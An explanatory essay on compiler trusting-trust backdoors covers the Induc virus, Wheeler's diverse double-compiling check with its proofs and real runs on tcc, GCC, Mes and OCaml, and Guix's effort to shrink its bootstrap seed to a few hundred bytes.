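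Induc copied itself when someone ran an infected program, as ordinary viruses do, so it could return after a repair. F-Secure's *0wn1ng Delphi* (2009) found that an infected program tries to infect Delphi again if the backup file is missing. ESET's simplest repair was to rename that backup to `SysConst.dcu`, which removes the file the virus looks for. Running an old infected program after this repair would probably have infected Delphi again, so developers also had to remove those programs, as ESET advised.

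It is unknown whether Induc's author was imitating Thompson. ESET wrote in 2009 that the author almost certainly knew Thompson's lecture, but its *The Induc virus is back* (2011) says only "perhaps". Neither gives any evidence beyond Induc's similarity to Thompson's attack.

### Why is no full trusting-trust attack known?

Malka and colleagues write that few implementations of the trusting-trust attack have been documented. Thompson's, Cox's and their own, on the Linux distribution NixOS, were all experiments. This may be because criminals and spies don't need such an attack. Cox writes that "No one needs Ken's backdoor". Developers routinely download and run code from strangers that almost nobody has checked, so attackers have easier ways in. In 2009, Securelist similarly doubted that criminals would adopt Induc's method, because simpler ones were available.

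Induc's later history supports this only in part. In August 2011, ESET discovered a version, Induc.C, that downloaded other malware, including a password stealer, so somebody did put the method to criminal use. But Induc.C could also infect any program on a USB stick, whether or not Delphi had compiled it, apparently because spreading only when developers compiled programs wasn't enough.

The SolarWinds intruders controlled a build server and worked hard to stay hidden, yet they chose to swap one source file. A self-copying compiler backdoor would have gained them little, because SolarWinds built Orion with Microsoft's tools, and a company that receives its compiler as a finished binary does not use the old compiler to build the new one. The same goes for Delphi and Xcode users. Thompson's second trigger, which copies the backdoor into each new version of the compiler, is useful only against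 people who build their own compilers from source, such as the developers of Rust, Go or GCC and the maintainers of Linux distributions. They are a much smaller group of targets, but a successful attack on one of them could reach a very large number of users.

These cases are limited evidence because they include only attacks that somebody caught, and simple attacks may be easier to catch. Full trusting-trust attacks could also be missing because they would be very hard to notice. Induc went unnoticed for months, even though every infected file contained its source code, because it did nothing visible. A careful attacker could hide much better. Malka and colleagues describe a backdoor that does nothing but copy itself into later versions of one tool, for "possibly years" before it reaches its real target, and leaves every other program alone.

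How much the absence of cases tells us depends on how likely we would be to hear of one. Let p be the probability that somebody gave to the existence of such an attack before looking at the record, and d the chance that an existing attack would be publicly known by now. If no case is known, the probability falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

As an illustration, if p starts at 20% and d is 90%, the absence of known cases lowers p to about 2%. If d is 10%, p falls only to about 18%.

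The value of d varies between attacks. A backdoor in a popular compiler that added visible code to many programs would probably not have stayed secret for long, because many people examine such programs, and PWB noticed Thompson's compiler simply because it kept growing. The record is therefore fairly good evidence against an attack of that kind. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that targets one organisation or has not acted yet. Victims and intelligence agencies may also keep what they know secret. The Strawhorse research became public through a leak, and Apple's count of XcodeGhost's victims through a lawsuit.

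Cox observes that even for open-source systems such as Linux, almost nobody checks whether the distributed binaries match the source. Until more people do, the chance of detecting a well-hidden backdoor will stay low, and the lack of known cases will mostly reflect how rarely anyone looks.

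## How does a second compiler expose the backdoor, and what does the check prove?

Thompson's backdoor survives every rebuild because the tampered compiler does the rebuilding. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) rebuilds the compiler from its source with a second, preferably unrelated, compiler instead of the suspect binary, then compares the result with that binary bit for bit.

The programmer Henry Spencer posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler (2010) named the method, set out its conditions and reported the first public demonstration in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which he first presented at a conference in 2005. His 2009 dissertation extends the method to more compilers and adds formal proofs.

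### The procedure

In the dissertation, Wheeler writes a compiler binary as a small c with a capital letter, and its source as an s with the same letter:

- cA is the compiler under test, and sA is the source its developers give for it.
- cP is the parent compiler with which the developers say they built cA, and sP is the source of cP.
- cT is the trusted compiler.

With brackets, c(s, b) still stands for the binary that results when compiler b compiles source s. The developers' claim is therefore cA = c(sA, cP). A tester checks it in three steps:

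1. Compile sP with cT. This gives stage1 = c(sP, cT).
2. Compile sA with stage1. This gives stage2 = c(sA, stage1).
3. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

Neither cA nor cP runs at any point, so a backdoor in either of them has no opportunity to act.

Wheeler advises testers to repeat the developers' own build, which he calls a regeneration check, before trying any more sophisticated check. If the regeneration check fails, DDC will fail too. Passing it does not rule out a backdoor, because Thompson's compiler passes it.

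### Why two different compilers end in the same bits

The files stage1 and cP will almost certainly differ, because different compilers produced them. But both were compiled from sP, so they should give the same output for the same input, just as two differently compiled copies of a program that adds 2 and 2 both print 4. cP compiled sA into cA, and stage1 compiles sA into stage2, so the binaries cA and stage2 should be identical.

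The bytes of a binary depend on its source and on how the compiler translates that source into instructions. For example, a program on an ordinary PC can set a register to zero by loading the number 0 into it, or by combining the register with itself using an operation called exclusive-or, which always leaves 0. Suppose cT always uses the load, while sP describes a compiler that always uses exclusive-or. Because cT produced stage1, stage1 sets its own registers to zero with loads. But when stage1 or cP compiles another program, it generates exclusive-ors, because sP specifies them. The use of loads by cT therefore affects the bytes of stage1 but not the bytes of the programs that stage1 compiles.

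DDC compiles the source twice because compiling it once with cT would produce a file that differs from cA even if nobody had tampered with anything.

cT can even produce code for a different kind of processor. Wheeler's 2005 paper gives the example of a compiler for PCs whose source the tester compiles with a cT for Motorola's 68000 processor. stage1 then runs on a 68000 machine but still generates PC code, since that is what its source describes.

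### Thompson's compiler as a worked example

This example is derived from the definitions, not from an experiment. As before, s is the clean source of the C compiler, b the clean binary and b\* Thompson's tampered one. Assume that the clean compiler reproduces itself, so c(s, b) = b. The tester receives b\* as the official compiler and is told that both it and its parent came from s, so cA = b\* and sA = sP = s.

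Suppose cT is another, independently written compiler that accepts the C of 1975 and has no trigger for s. Suppose also that the assembler, the linker and the rest of the system are sound.

1. The tester runs the regeneration check. It passes, since c(s, b\*) = b\*.
2. The tester compiles s with cT. When cT reaches `while(getline()) {`, one of the lines that Thompson's backdoor looks for, it translates the line as it stands. The result, stage1, is a clean compiler whose machine code has cT's habits.
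3. The tester compiles s with stage1. Both stage1 and b are faithful translations of s, so stage2 = c(s, stage1) = c(s, b) = b.
4. The tester compares stage2 with cA. One is b and the other is b\*, so the check fails.

The sizes alone would reveal the tampering, since b\* is about a fifth larger than b. The tester does not need to suspect `login` or know what a trigger looks like, because any payload that changes the compiler's own binary shows up as a difference between the two binaries.

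The version that the PWB group copied grew when they recompiled it, so it would already have failed the regeneration check. Wheeler (2019), in *Dissertation Errata for “Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling”*, cites this growth when he corrects his earlier statement that nobody ever detected the attack. He adds that an attacker with more resources could have tested the backdoor and avoided the bug.

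### Four cases

The example assumed a clean cT. Suppose instead that cT may contain a trigger for s, with a payload that makes stage1 behave like b\*. There are then four possibilities:

| Compiler under test | Trusted compiler | stage1 behaves like | stage2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean (b) | clean | b | b | match, and cA is sound |
| tampered (b\*) | clean | b | b | mismatch, which exposes the backdoor |
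| clean (b) | tampered | b\* | b\* | mismatch, although cA is sound |
| tampered (b\*) | tampered in the same way | b\* | b\* | match, and the backdoor stays hidden |

A tester cannot distinguish the two mismatches by the result alone, but repeating the check with another trusted compiler helps. If the new stage2 matches cA, suspicion moves to the first cT. If it matches the old stage2 instead, the fault is more likely to be in cA.

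DDC gives false reassurance only when both compilers are tampered with in the same way. This is hard to arrange, because the backdoor in cT has to recognise s and its payload has to lead to exactly the bytes of b\*. If two attackers had separately put password backdoors into the two compilers, the results would almost certainly differ and the check would fail.

The tester also chooses cT, possibly long after the attack, so an attacker has to tamper with every compiler that a tester might pick. The tester has to protect only the ones actually used. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to protect everything and an attacker needs only one weak point. A tester could even write a small compiler for the purpose and keep it secret.

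### Compilers with a different parent

In the worked example, the compiler and its parent have the same source. Wheeler's 2005 paper covers only this case, which is common because builds like GCC's end with the compiler compiling its own source. In the paper's notation, A is the compiler under test, sA is its source, and T is the trusted compiler. The tester compares A with c(sA, c(sA, T)), which is the result of compiling sA with T and then compiling sA again with the compiler that produces.

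The 2005 procedure fails if the parent compiler had a different source. Suppose the developers used version 4 of a compiler to build the released version 5. The released machine code reflects how version 4 generates code. A tester who follows the procedure compiles the source of version 5 twice, so the second result reflects how version 5 generates code. The two files differ even though nobody inserted a backdoor.

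The 2009 procedure builds stage1 from the source of version 4 and stage2 from the source of version 5. Stage2, like cA, is then version 5 compiled by version 4, so the two match. The procedure also covers parents that differ only in a compiler option or a library, and compilers that depend on each other. Wheeler's example is a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java, each of which builds the other. The tester uses cT to break this circular dependency.

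The more general check requires more reading, because the source of the parent now matters as much as that of the compiler under test. In Thompson's attack, let s\* again be the source that still contains both of his tests. If he had truthfully told the tester that the parent came from s\*, stage1 would have been a faithful translation of s\*, stage2 would have been b\*, and the check would have passed. But the tester would then have had s\* and could have found both tests by reading it. If Thompson had given a false account of the parent, DDC would have exposed it.

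Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which someone who can change a compiler's stored source adds a self-copying backdoor to version 2 and removes it from version 3. The source of version 3 is clean, but its binary inherits the backdoor from version 2, so a tester who reads only the newest source would miss it. Wheeler advises running DDC on every release before anyone uses it as a compiler, or at least at unpredictable times. Reading every change to the source would also work, if the readers were thorough enough.

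### What Wheeler proved

Wheeler's dissertation contains three formal proofs. He first wrote proofs by hand, but did not consider that the compilations might run on different systems. A program called prover9 found the final versions, and another, ivy, checked each step. A third, mace4, confirmed that the assumptions do not contradict one another, which matters because any conclusion can be proved from contradictory assumptions. There is little doubt that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but the tester still has to establish whether the assumptions hold for a particular compiler.

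In the proofs, a binary "exactly corresponds" to its source if it does what the source specifies and nothing more, less or different. In plain words, the three results are:

1. **A match means that cA corresponds to sA.** The proof assumes that cT translates sP correctly and that sP describes a compiler that translates sA correctly.
2. **An honestly built compiler always matches.** The proof assumes that cT translates sP correctly, that sP is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA, that cP corresponds to sP, and that the developers did produce cA by compiling sA with cP.
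3. **cP corresponds to sP if a sound compiler built it.** The proof assumes that the parent's own parent translated sP correctly and produced cP.

Since cT translates sP correctly, stage1 is the compiler that sP describes. That compiler translates sA correctly, so stage2 corresponds to sA. If cA has the same bits as stage2, then cA corresponds to sA too. The argument doesn't depend on where cA came from, so a match would prove the same thing even if a random number generator had produced cA's bytes.

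On its own, that result could be useless, because it would hold even if no real compiler ever matched. The second result, about honest builds, rules this out. The third supports one of the second result's assumptions by replacing a claim about the binary cP with claims about how cP was made. Wheeler keeps the third result separate because a parent compiler may not have a parent, for example if somebody translated sP into machine code by hand.

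Here, "portable" means that the compiler described by sP gives the same output on all the systems involved. Wheeler illustrates this with a C program that reads a number and adds one to it. Given 5, the program must print 6, whichever compiler built it. Given 2,147,483,648, two correct compilers may produce programs that print different results, because the C standard only guarantees that an ordinary integer variable can hold 16-bit values. The check requires portability only for the input sA, so the compiler described by sP may behave unpredictably on other inputs.

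The result holds only if no tool or system used for the check has a trigger that affects the two compilations, the comparison or the way the tester obtained the files. The tester usually has to edit the build instructions so that they call cT instead of the original compiler. Wheeler counts that edit as part of cT, so the tester has to trust it as well.

### When an assumption fails

If an ordinary bug makes cT translate sP wrongly, stage1 will probably malfunction and the check will fail, leaving the tester with a false alarm to investigate. A bug shared by cT and the compiler that built cP would be worse, because the files could match although both were wrong.

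In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, so separately written compilers might also share flaws. Wheeler replies that DDC involves only one pair of inputs, sP and sA, and that developers normally test a compiler on its own source. He also argues that two teams are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by mistake. His argument is convincing for backdoors but weaker for bugs, and he does not claim that DDC finds every bug.

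If sP has a fault that affects how it compiles sA, stage1 and cP share the fault, so the files match even though cA does not do what sA specifies. The pop-up attack puts such a fault in sP deliberately. A reviewer can find it by reading sP, but not by reading sA alone.

If sP is not deterministic or not portable, stage2 may differ from cA for a harmless reason. A match would still count, because the proof about matches does not assume that sP is deterministic or portable. A mismatch also results if the developers give a false account of how they built cA, whether because they are hiding something or because they forgot which library they used.

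Unsound tools can make the check report a false match or a false mismatch. A comparison program with its own trigger can report a match between files that differ. A faulty memory chip can change a byte and cause a mismatch, so Wheeler suggests testing the memory first. He also advises doing the check on an isolated machine that is running nothing else.

### What a mismatch proves

If stage2 differs from cA, at least one assumption behind the result about honest builds is false. The proof does not identify which one, and only some of the possibilities involve an attack. Even a binary that corresponds exactly to its source can fail the check, for example because somebody added unused bytes at the end, or because the developers built it with a different honest compiler from the one they recorded.

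To learn more, the tester has to trace the difference to its cause, which can take a long time in a large compiler. Sometimes the difference itself is evidence of malice, for instance if the suspect binary contains code that looks for a login program.

Wheeler lets the tester ignore a difference between the files, such as a stored build time, if the tester can show that it does not change what the program does. He warns that showing this can be extremely difficult when an adversary may have chosen the difference, and suggests comparing the files in a format that does not store the time.

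### Common misreadings

DDC does not expect different compilers to produce the same output. The belief that it does seems to be the misreading that troubles Wheeler most. In *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, he complains that he denied this in both works and that "somehow it does not sink in". A mistake in the 2005 paper probably added to the confusion. One sentence wrongly requires c(sA, T), the output of the trusted compiler, to be identical to A. Wheeler's page corrects c(sA, T) to c(sA, A), the regeneration check.

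A "trusted" compiler cT may still have many faults and backdoors, as long as none of them affects this check. It may also be slow, incomplete or non-deterministic. It only needs to compile one program, sP, correctly.

To gain confidence in the second compiler, cT, the tester can choose one that shares no code with cA, the compiler under test. Preferably, no ancestor of cA has compiled cT either, since a tampered ancestor could have planted a backdoor in it. An old compiler is better than a new one, because a backdoor in it would need a trigger for a program that did not yet exist. The tester must be sure that the copy is old, so Wheeler recommends original media over a fresh download. Running the check on a different operating system and processor helps against triggers that depend on those. The tester can also use an earlier version of cA as cT, but this gives weaker evidence because both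 versions may have inherited the same backdoor.

cT may be too slow or limited to use for everything. More importantly, anyone who relied on cT alone would be back in the situation Thompson described, where an attacker needs to tamper with only one program. To defeat DDC, an attacker has to tamper with both compilers in matching ways.

Passing the check does not show that a compiler is harmless. If sA contains a backdoor, a faithful binary contains it too. Wheeler's example is a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added calls for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. DDC would not normally detect this, because it tests only whether the binary corresponds to the source. A pass also applies only to the file tested. Another copy with the same name and version number may differ, so testers should publish the hashes of the binary and source they checked.

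### Does DDC "fully" counter the attack?

Wheeler gives two reasons for the word "fully" in his title. The first is to distinguish the dissertation from the 2005 paper, which could not deal with compilers built by a different parent. The word is accurate in this sense, since the 2009 procedure works whatever the parent was. Second, he argues that everybody has to trust other people, so the real problem was the lack of a practical way to check independently that a compiler binary matches its source, and DDC provides one.

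The claim is harder to defend if "fully" describes how certain the tester can be. With DDC, trust in cA depends on trust in cT. The tester can run DDC on cT with a third compiler and on that one with a fourth, but Wheeler concedes that the series has to end in a compiler trusted on other grounds or return to an earlier one. He compares a pass to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, unless someone has formally proved that cT and the systems used for the check are sound. Each additional check with an unrelated compiler makes an undetected backdoor less likely, but not impossible.

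DDC also requires the source code of the compiler and of its parent, so people who use a closed-source compiler cannot run the check themselves. If the supplier cooperated, a government agency or another outside body could run it for them and publish the hashes. DDC also requires a second compiler for the language, and some languages have only one. Wheeler answers that somebody can write another, which can be slow and needs to support only what sP uses. That is reasonable, but it may still take a lot of work.

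So "fully" is fair as a description of which compilers the method can handle, but it overstates the assurance that a single pass gives.

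## What has happened when the check was run on real compilers?

When Wheeler began his work, he found no public evidence that anyone had run DDC. On a GCC mailing list in 2004, one developer knew of no current effort, and another replied, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Wheeler then ran the check on four compiler binaries, reporting the first run in his 2005 paper and the other three in his dissertation.

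| Compiler under test | Trusted compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny C Compiler (tcc) 0.9.22 | GCC 3.4.3 | match, after two repairs to tcc's source |
| Goerigk's correct Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | match |
| Goerigk's corrupted Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | mismatch, which exposed the backdoor |
| C compiler of GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's icc 11.0 | match, after a repair to GCC's build |

### The Tiny C Compiler

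Wheeler chose Fabrice Bellard's tcc because it was small, fast and open source. To make a binary to test, he compiled tcc 0.9.20 with GCC, then worked up through 0.9.21 to 0.9.22, letting each version compile itself. He then acted as a user who has only the last binary and its source.

GCC was both an ancestor of this binary and the trusted compiler, so the run could not have exposed a backdoor that came from GCC. It did test whether the procedure works in practice.

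At first, stage2 differed from the original binary, even though that binary had passed the regeneration check. After much searching, Wheeler traced the difference to two ordinary defects in tcc.

The first problem concerned small numbers. On a PC processor, an instruction can hold a number between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four. To find out whether a number fits, tcc cuts it down to one byte, expands it again and compares the result with the original. For example, −36 is FFFFFFDC in hexadecimal, and cutting it down leaves DC. A correct compiler restores the sign when it expands the byte, which gives FFFFFFDC again, so the number fits. But tcc 0.9.22 mistranslated this comparison when it compiled its own source. The resulting compiler didn't restore the sign, so it compared 000000DC with FFFFFFDC and used four bytes.

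A tcc that had compiled itself therefore wrote some six-byte instructions where three bytes would do. Stage1, which GCC had compiled correctly, wrote the three-byte forms. Both forms do the same thing when run, but they made the files differ. The compiler that built the parent had not translated sP correctly, so Wheeler's proofs did not guarantee a match. The defect was already on tcc's to-do list, but Wheeler noticed the entry only after he had tracked the problem down.

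The second defect was in how tcc stores high-precision numbers. Each takes up 12 bytes, but tcc's source code set only the 10 that it uses. For the constant 0.0, the tcc that GCC had built wrote eleven zero bytes followed by C9, while the tcc that had built itself wrote twelve zero bytes. Programs ignore the extra bytes, but the difference still made the bit-for-bit comparison fail.

Wheeler worked around both defects with small edits to tcc's source, and the files then matched. To cover the original, unedited 0.9.22, he treated it as a later version, made from the verified one by undoing his edits. He read those few lines and saw that they contained no trigger, so he compiled the original source with the verified binary. He had to compile it once more than usual because undoing the edits brought the first defect back. This way, a tester can extend a passed check from one version to the next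 by reading only what changed.

### A correct compiler and its corrupted twin

Goerigk had written two small Lisp compilers for his own research, one correct and one with a deliberate backdoor. Wheeler adapted them to the Common Lisp dialect because its many implementations gave him a wide choice of trusted compilers.

Both compilers correctly translated a program that calculates factorials. Both also reproduced themselves from the correct source, so the corrupted one passed the regeneration check. Their outputs differed when Wheeler gave them a "login" program.

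He then compiled the correct source using GNU Clisp, a separate Common Lisp system. The resulting stage2 was identical to the correct binary and different from the corrupted one. The differences showed that the corrupted compiler checked its input against the pattern of a login program and inserted special code when it found a match.

This run confirms that DDC can expose a working trusting-trust attack, but the conditions were favourable. The compilers were tiny, Wheeler knew that one was corrupted, and their output was human-readable nested lists for a simulated machine. In tcc, two harmless defects had already caused him a great deal of work.

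Later experiments have also used planted backdoors. On his web page, Wheeler describes 2018 work by Yrjan Skrimstad of the University of Oslo, who put a self-copying backdoor into a Go compiler and detected it with DDC, starting from three different compilers. Wheeler also lists a 2023 master's thesis in which Niklas Rosencrantz applies the attack and the defence to a hypothetical bitcoin theft.

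### GCC

To show that DDC works on an industrial-size compiler, Wheeler and his colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried it on the GCC binaries that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. They failed because Fedora had not recorded everything that went into its builds, and some builds depended on software that Fedora did not ship. An engineer at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, later tried and failed to supply the missing information.

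Wheeler built his own copy of GCC to test. He needed a version that his trusted compiler, Intel's icc, could compile. The Intel compiler gave error messages on GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 and 4.1.2, and Fedora's GCC 4.3 could not compile GCC 3.1.1, so he chose 3.0.4. He thought icc was a reasonable choice because a separate company made it, and because GCC's licence would have made it legally risky for Intel to copy GCC's code into a proprietary product.

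Three obstacles remained:

1. The full path of the directory where the build took place ends up inside the binary. Wheeler had to use the same path for both builds.
2. GCC's build script used an outdated form of the command `tail`, which newer systems misread as a request for a file with an odd name. A setting restored the old meaning.
3. The stage2 files still differed from the compiler under test. According to GCC's documentation, each stage rebuilds the whole compiler. In fact, the build copied one library of helper routines, libiberty, from the first stage into the second, because the build tool judged it to be up to date. The finished GCC was therefore a mixture of machine code from two different compilers.

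The third cause took a long time to find. Wheeler changed the build on both sides to recompile libiberty, and the results then matched bit for bit.

The match shows that DDC can handle a compiler as large as GCC. It did not clear any GCC binary that people were using, because Wheeler had made the tested binary for the experiment. He also checked only the C compiler and trusted the assembler, linker, archiver, C library and operating system. Leaving those tools unchecked matters more now that Malka and colleagues have put a self-copying backdoor into `strip`, which comes from the same package as the GNU assembler and linker.

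### Mes on three distributions

GNU Mes consists of a small Scheme interpreter and a C compiler that can build each other, and Guix uses it early in its bootstrap. According to Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019), people from the Guix, Nix and Debian distributions rebuilt Mes at a meeting in Marrakesh. Each used a different major version of GCC to compile a first Mes, then used that Mes to compile the source again. The three final binaries were identical. A later build starting from tcc produced the same binary, and the project published its SHA-256 hash so that anyone could repeat the build and compare the result.

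The participants compared their results with one another instead of starting from a suspect binary, and Guix and Debian then distributed the common result. The logic is still that of DDC, and Wheeler agreed in an email that Cascadian (2020) quotes in *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* He believed it was the first public use of DDC on a binary by anyone but himself.

Wheeler adds that the run increases confidence only to a limited extent. The three versions of GCC share most of their history, so they could have inherited the same backdoor, and the distributions share components such as the Linux kernel and the standard C library. The tcc build helps, but Wheeler calls its details sketchy. In 2019 the participants hoped to repeat the run with Clang and with Microsoft's C compiler, which would be a much stronger test.

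### Writing a second compiler for OCaml

C has many compilers to choose from. Most languages do not, and Wheeler's answer was that somebody can write another. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022), in *Debootstrapping without Archeology*, did this for the language OCaml. Its official source comes with compiled copies of the compiler and of a helper program, because the build cannot start without them. Their project, Camlboot, replaces these copies with a stack of simple programs:

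1. A C compiler builds `ocamlrun`, which is part of OCaml's official source. It executes bytecode, instructions for a simulated machine.
2. `minicomp`, a new compiler of about 3,300 lines, translates a small subset of OCaml into bytecode. It is a program in Scheme, a much simpler language.
3. `interp`, a new interpreter for most of OCaml, uses only that subset, so `minicomp` can compile it.
4. `interp` runs the source of the official compiler directly, and the official compiler, running in this way, compiles itself.
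5. The resulting binary compiles the official source again, and the tester compares the outcome with what the supplied binaries produce.

The stack only has to run one program correctly, the official OCaml compiler. `interp` does not check types, because a valid OCaml program behaves the same without type checking. It also lacks features that the compiler's source never uses.

OCaml has two compilers, one that produces bytecode and one that produces machine code. Courant and colleagues first tried to save work by using the bytecode compiler, whose back end has about 4,000 lines, compared with 40,000 for the other. This failed because the bytecode compiler saves some of its tables with a built-in OCaml routine, and under `interp` that routine wrote them in a format that `ocamlrun` could not read. They switched to the machine-code compiler, which required adding support for OCaml's objects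 to `interp`.

Combining a simple interpreter with a simple compiler is slow. In one measurement, the official compiler ran 27,500 times faster on its own than under `interp`. The first complete run took more than 30 hours. Building a faster copy of `interp` first and slightly improving `minicomp` cut this to about 14 hours. Running several compilations at once cut it to just under four hours. An ordinary OCaml build on several processor cores takes less than two minutes.

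The final binaries matched for OCaml 4.07.1. Courant and colleagues describe this as proof that the supplied binaries contain no trusting-trust attack. As with Wheeler's results, the proof depends on other tools, in this case the C compiler that builds `ocamlrun` and the Scheme system that runs `minicomp`. To defeat the check, a backdoor in either would have had to recognise software written for this project and make the build produce exactly the bytes of the official binary, which is very unlikely.

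The final design took less than two person-months, not counting earlier attempts. That is modest effort for a widely used language, but it checked only one release. In *Compiler reproducibility and OCaml*, a discussion on the OCaml forum, one of Camlboot's developers explains that version 4.07 is the one known to work well, and that experiments with later versions are mostly unfinished because nobody has made them a priority. The developer never expected to find a backdoor, but thought the check worthwhile because the handling of the supplied binaries relied mostly on trusting people.

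### Rebuilding instead of comparing

DDC checks the suspect binary and leaves it in use. A user can also rebuild the compiler without using the suspect binary at any step, and then switch to the rebuilt version.

Rust's first compiler was written in OCaml, so in principle somebody could start there and repeat every step since. A contributor to *Understanding how the Rust compiler is built*, a thread on a Rust forum, estimates that there were hundreds if not thousands of steps between the first self-hosting compiler and version 1.0, because developers at one time replaced the starting binary every few days.

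John Hodge's mrustc, a partial Rust compiler in C++ that he started in 2016, avoids this. Like Camlboot, it skips work that a correct program does not need, in this case the analysis of how long each piece of data stays valid. Courant and colleagues report that in 2022 mrustc could build Rust 1.39.0, from November 2019, which could build 1.40, and so on up to 1.56, then the newest version. Each version took about three hours to build, so they estimated one or two days for the whole chain.

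Building through mrustc produces a Rust compiler with no official Rust binary among its ancestors. People who download the official binary learn nothing about it from this build unless somebody compares the two. In *Compile rustc entirely from sources, no binaries*, a thread on the Rust developers' forum, one participant wished that a few reputable companies would run the mrustc chain and confirm after each release that the official checksum matched. The comparison can also be hard. One developer who set out to compare two builds of Rust 1.54.0, one of them made through mrustc, found that even the ordinary build produced different files in its second and third stages. The small `rustc` program matched, but the large library that does most of the compiling did not.

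The same choice came up for GCC in November 2023, when Martin Monperrus, later one of the researchers behind the `strip` attack, told a Reproducible Builds mailing list that his group was looking for a ready-to-use package pipeline that ran DDC on GCC. Andrius replied in *diverse double-compilation* that once a trusted chain has compiled GCC, the result is trustworthy and no comparison is needed. He suggested live-bootstrap, a project that builds up to GCC 13 with reproducible output. His argument holds for people who adopt the rebuilt GCC, but everyone else still has an unchecked binary. Cascadian, writing as vagrant in *GNU Mes 0.25 released*, hoped for a bootstrap with built-in DDC as a long-term goal.

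Wheeler lists one newer project, Laurent Huberdeau's C toolchain of January 2026, as related work rather than as a DDC run. That toolchain starts from the standard Unix command shell. Another newer project, *trust chain*, claims on its undated project page that GCC and a chain starting from raw bytes produce an identical early stage of the project's own compiler, and that an automatic test repeats the comparison after every change. These are the project's own claims, so they deserve less weight than the runs by Wheeler or Courant and colleagues.

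### Go's chain of releases

The Go project avoids the circle with a rule that each release builds the next. Cox concludes that there is "no place for a binary-only backdoor to hide". This holds for someone who rebuilds the whole chain from Go 1.4, which is written in C, but someone who builds this year's Go with a downloaded copy of last year's still depends on that binary.

The Go team has also published programs that let anyone rebuild its toolchains and compare the results with the distributed files. The team used them to verify one version of the Go toolchain that the Linux distribution Ubuntu ships, without running Ubuntu. A match cannot rule out a backdoor inherited from an earlier release. To rule one out, the tester has to go back to Go 1.4.

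At that point the chain depends on whichever C compiler builds Go 1.4. A tester can apply DDC there, with Go 1.4 as the parent, Go 1.5 as the compiler under test, and two unrelated C compilers in turn as the trusted compiler. If only one of the C compilers had a backdoor that reached Go 1.5, the results would differ.

### What the check costs

People needed weeks or months to prepare these checks and explain the mismatches, while even Camlboot's slowest run finished in a day and a half.

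Much of that work goes into making output deterministic. The developers of Steel Bank Common Lisp, a Lisp compiler, wanted a build that gives the same result whichever Lisp system compiles it. According to Wheeler, they had to fix functions that returned the members of a set in no fixed order, sorting that could leave equal items in either order, and code that relied on the initial contents of arrays, which the language does not define. Their main aim was to remove bugs that are hard to find, and the tcc run shows that DDC can also reveal such bugs, so the effort has benefits beyond security.

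Old software also has to keep compiling on today's machines. Courant and colleagues describe how Ricardo Wurmus made it possible in 2017 to build Java from source, starting with Jikes, an old Java compiler written in C++. Jikes can build version 0.93 of a free Java library but nothing later, and the next step similarly needs version 1.5.1 of another program. New processors make it harder to keep such old versions working. GCC gained support for the RISC-V processor family only in version 7.5.0, which itself needs a C++ compiler. Guix reports that Ekaitz Zarraga therefore had to add the support to the much older GCC 4.6.5.

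The hardest requirement to meet is a second compiler that can handle the parent's source. Wheeler's trouble with icc shows that this is difficult even for C, and he advises compiler developers to test their source regularly with other compilers. Several widely used compilers had no independent second compiler that could build their current source:

- **GHC, the main Haskell compiler.** Other Haskell compilers exist, but in 2022 Courant and colleagues knew of none that could build it. Wurmus had managed to run one of them, nhc98, from source, but it lacks many of the features that GHC's code uses.
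- **Rust.** mrustc handles only certain older releases, so a tester has to build every release in between.
- **OCaml after 4.07.** Camlboot's support for later versions is mostly unfinished.
- **Zig.** Its developers dropped their C++ implementation and now start from a large binary file.

For Rust and OCaml, a tester can verify an old release and build forward from it. GHC had no such starting point in 2022.

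## Can a whole operating system be built from a program small enough to read?

DDC lets a tester trust a second compiler instead of the one being tested, but the second is usually also a binary that nobody has read. Camlboot, which rebuilt OCaml's compiler, still needs a C compiler and a Scheme system to start. Wheeler accepted that a chain of compilers like this has to end in something the tester trusts for other reasons. People who work on bootstrappable builds want it to end in a program small enough for a person to check every byte, and they want to build everything else from source.

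Guix defines software as bootstrappable when it does not depend on a binary seed that nobody can build from source. The Haskell compiler GHC did not qualify in 2022 because no other known compiler could build it. The Bootstrappable Builds project tries to make such seeds as few and as small as possible.

The main example is GNU Guix, which builds each package from a recipe that lists the package's inputs. Together the recipes form a graph, with the binaries that no recipe produces at the bottom. Jan Nieuwenhuizen, who maintains GNU Mes and did much of the work on Guix's seed, argues that anyone who thinks software should always be buildable from source must see the trusting-trust attack as "only a symptom" of a missing bootstrap.

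### How Guix shrank its seed

Guix used to start like other Linux distributions, from about 250 MB of finished binaries. These built the program `make`, then a few file utilities, and eventually the GCC that compiled the ordinary packages. The developers reduced the seed three times:

| When | What they removed | What was left | Size of the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 2019 | | GCC, assembler, linker and C library (130 MB); shell, utilities and Guile (120 MB) | about 250 MB |
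| 2019 | GCC, assembler, linker and C library | Mes and its helper tools, shell, utilities, Guile | about 145 MB |
| 2020 | shell and utilities | Mes and its helper tools (12 MiB), Guile (48 MiB) | about 60 MiB |
| 2023 | Mes and its helper tools | hex0, a program of 357 bytes, next to a Guile of 25 MiB | 357 bytes, by Guix's count |

(A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.) Guile is an implementation of the language Scheme, and Guix uses it to run its builds.

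The 2019 reduction removed the tools that Guix's manual then called the most critical from a trust perspective. Mes, with a tiny assembler and linker called MesCC-Tools, replaced GCC at the bottom of the graph. The seed still contained Guile, so for the 2020 reduction the developers replaced the Bash shell with Gash, a shell written in Scheme, and utilities such as `sed` and `tar` with other Scheme programs. Guile can run all of these from source, so the seed no longer needed binaries for the shell and utilities.

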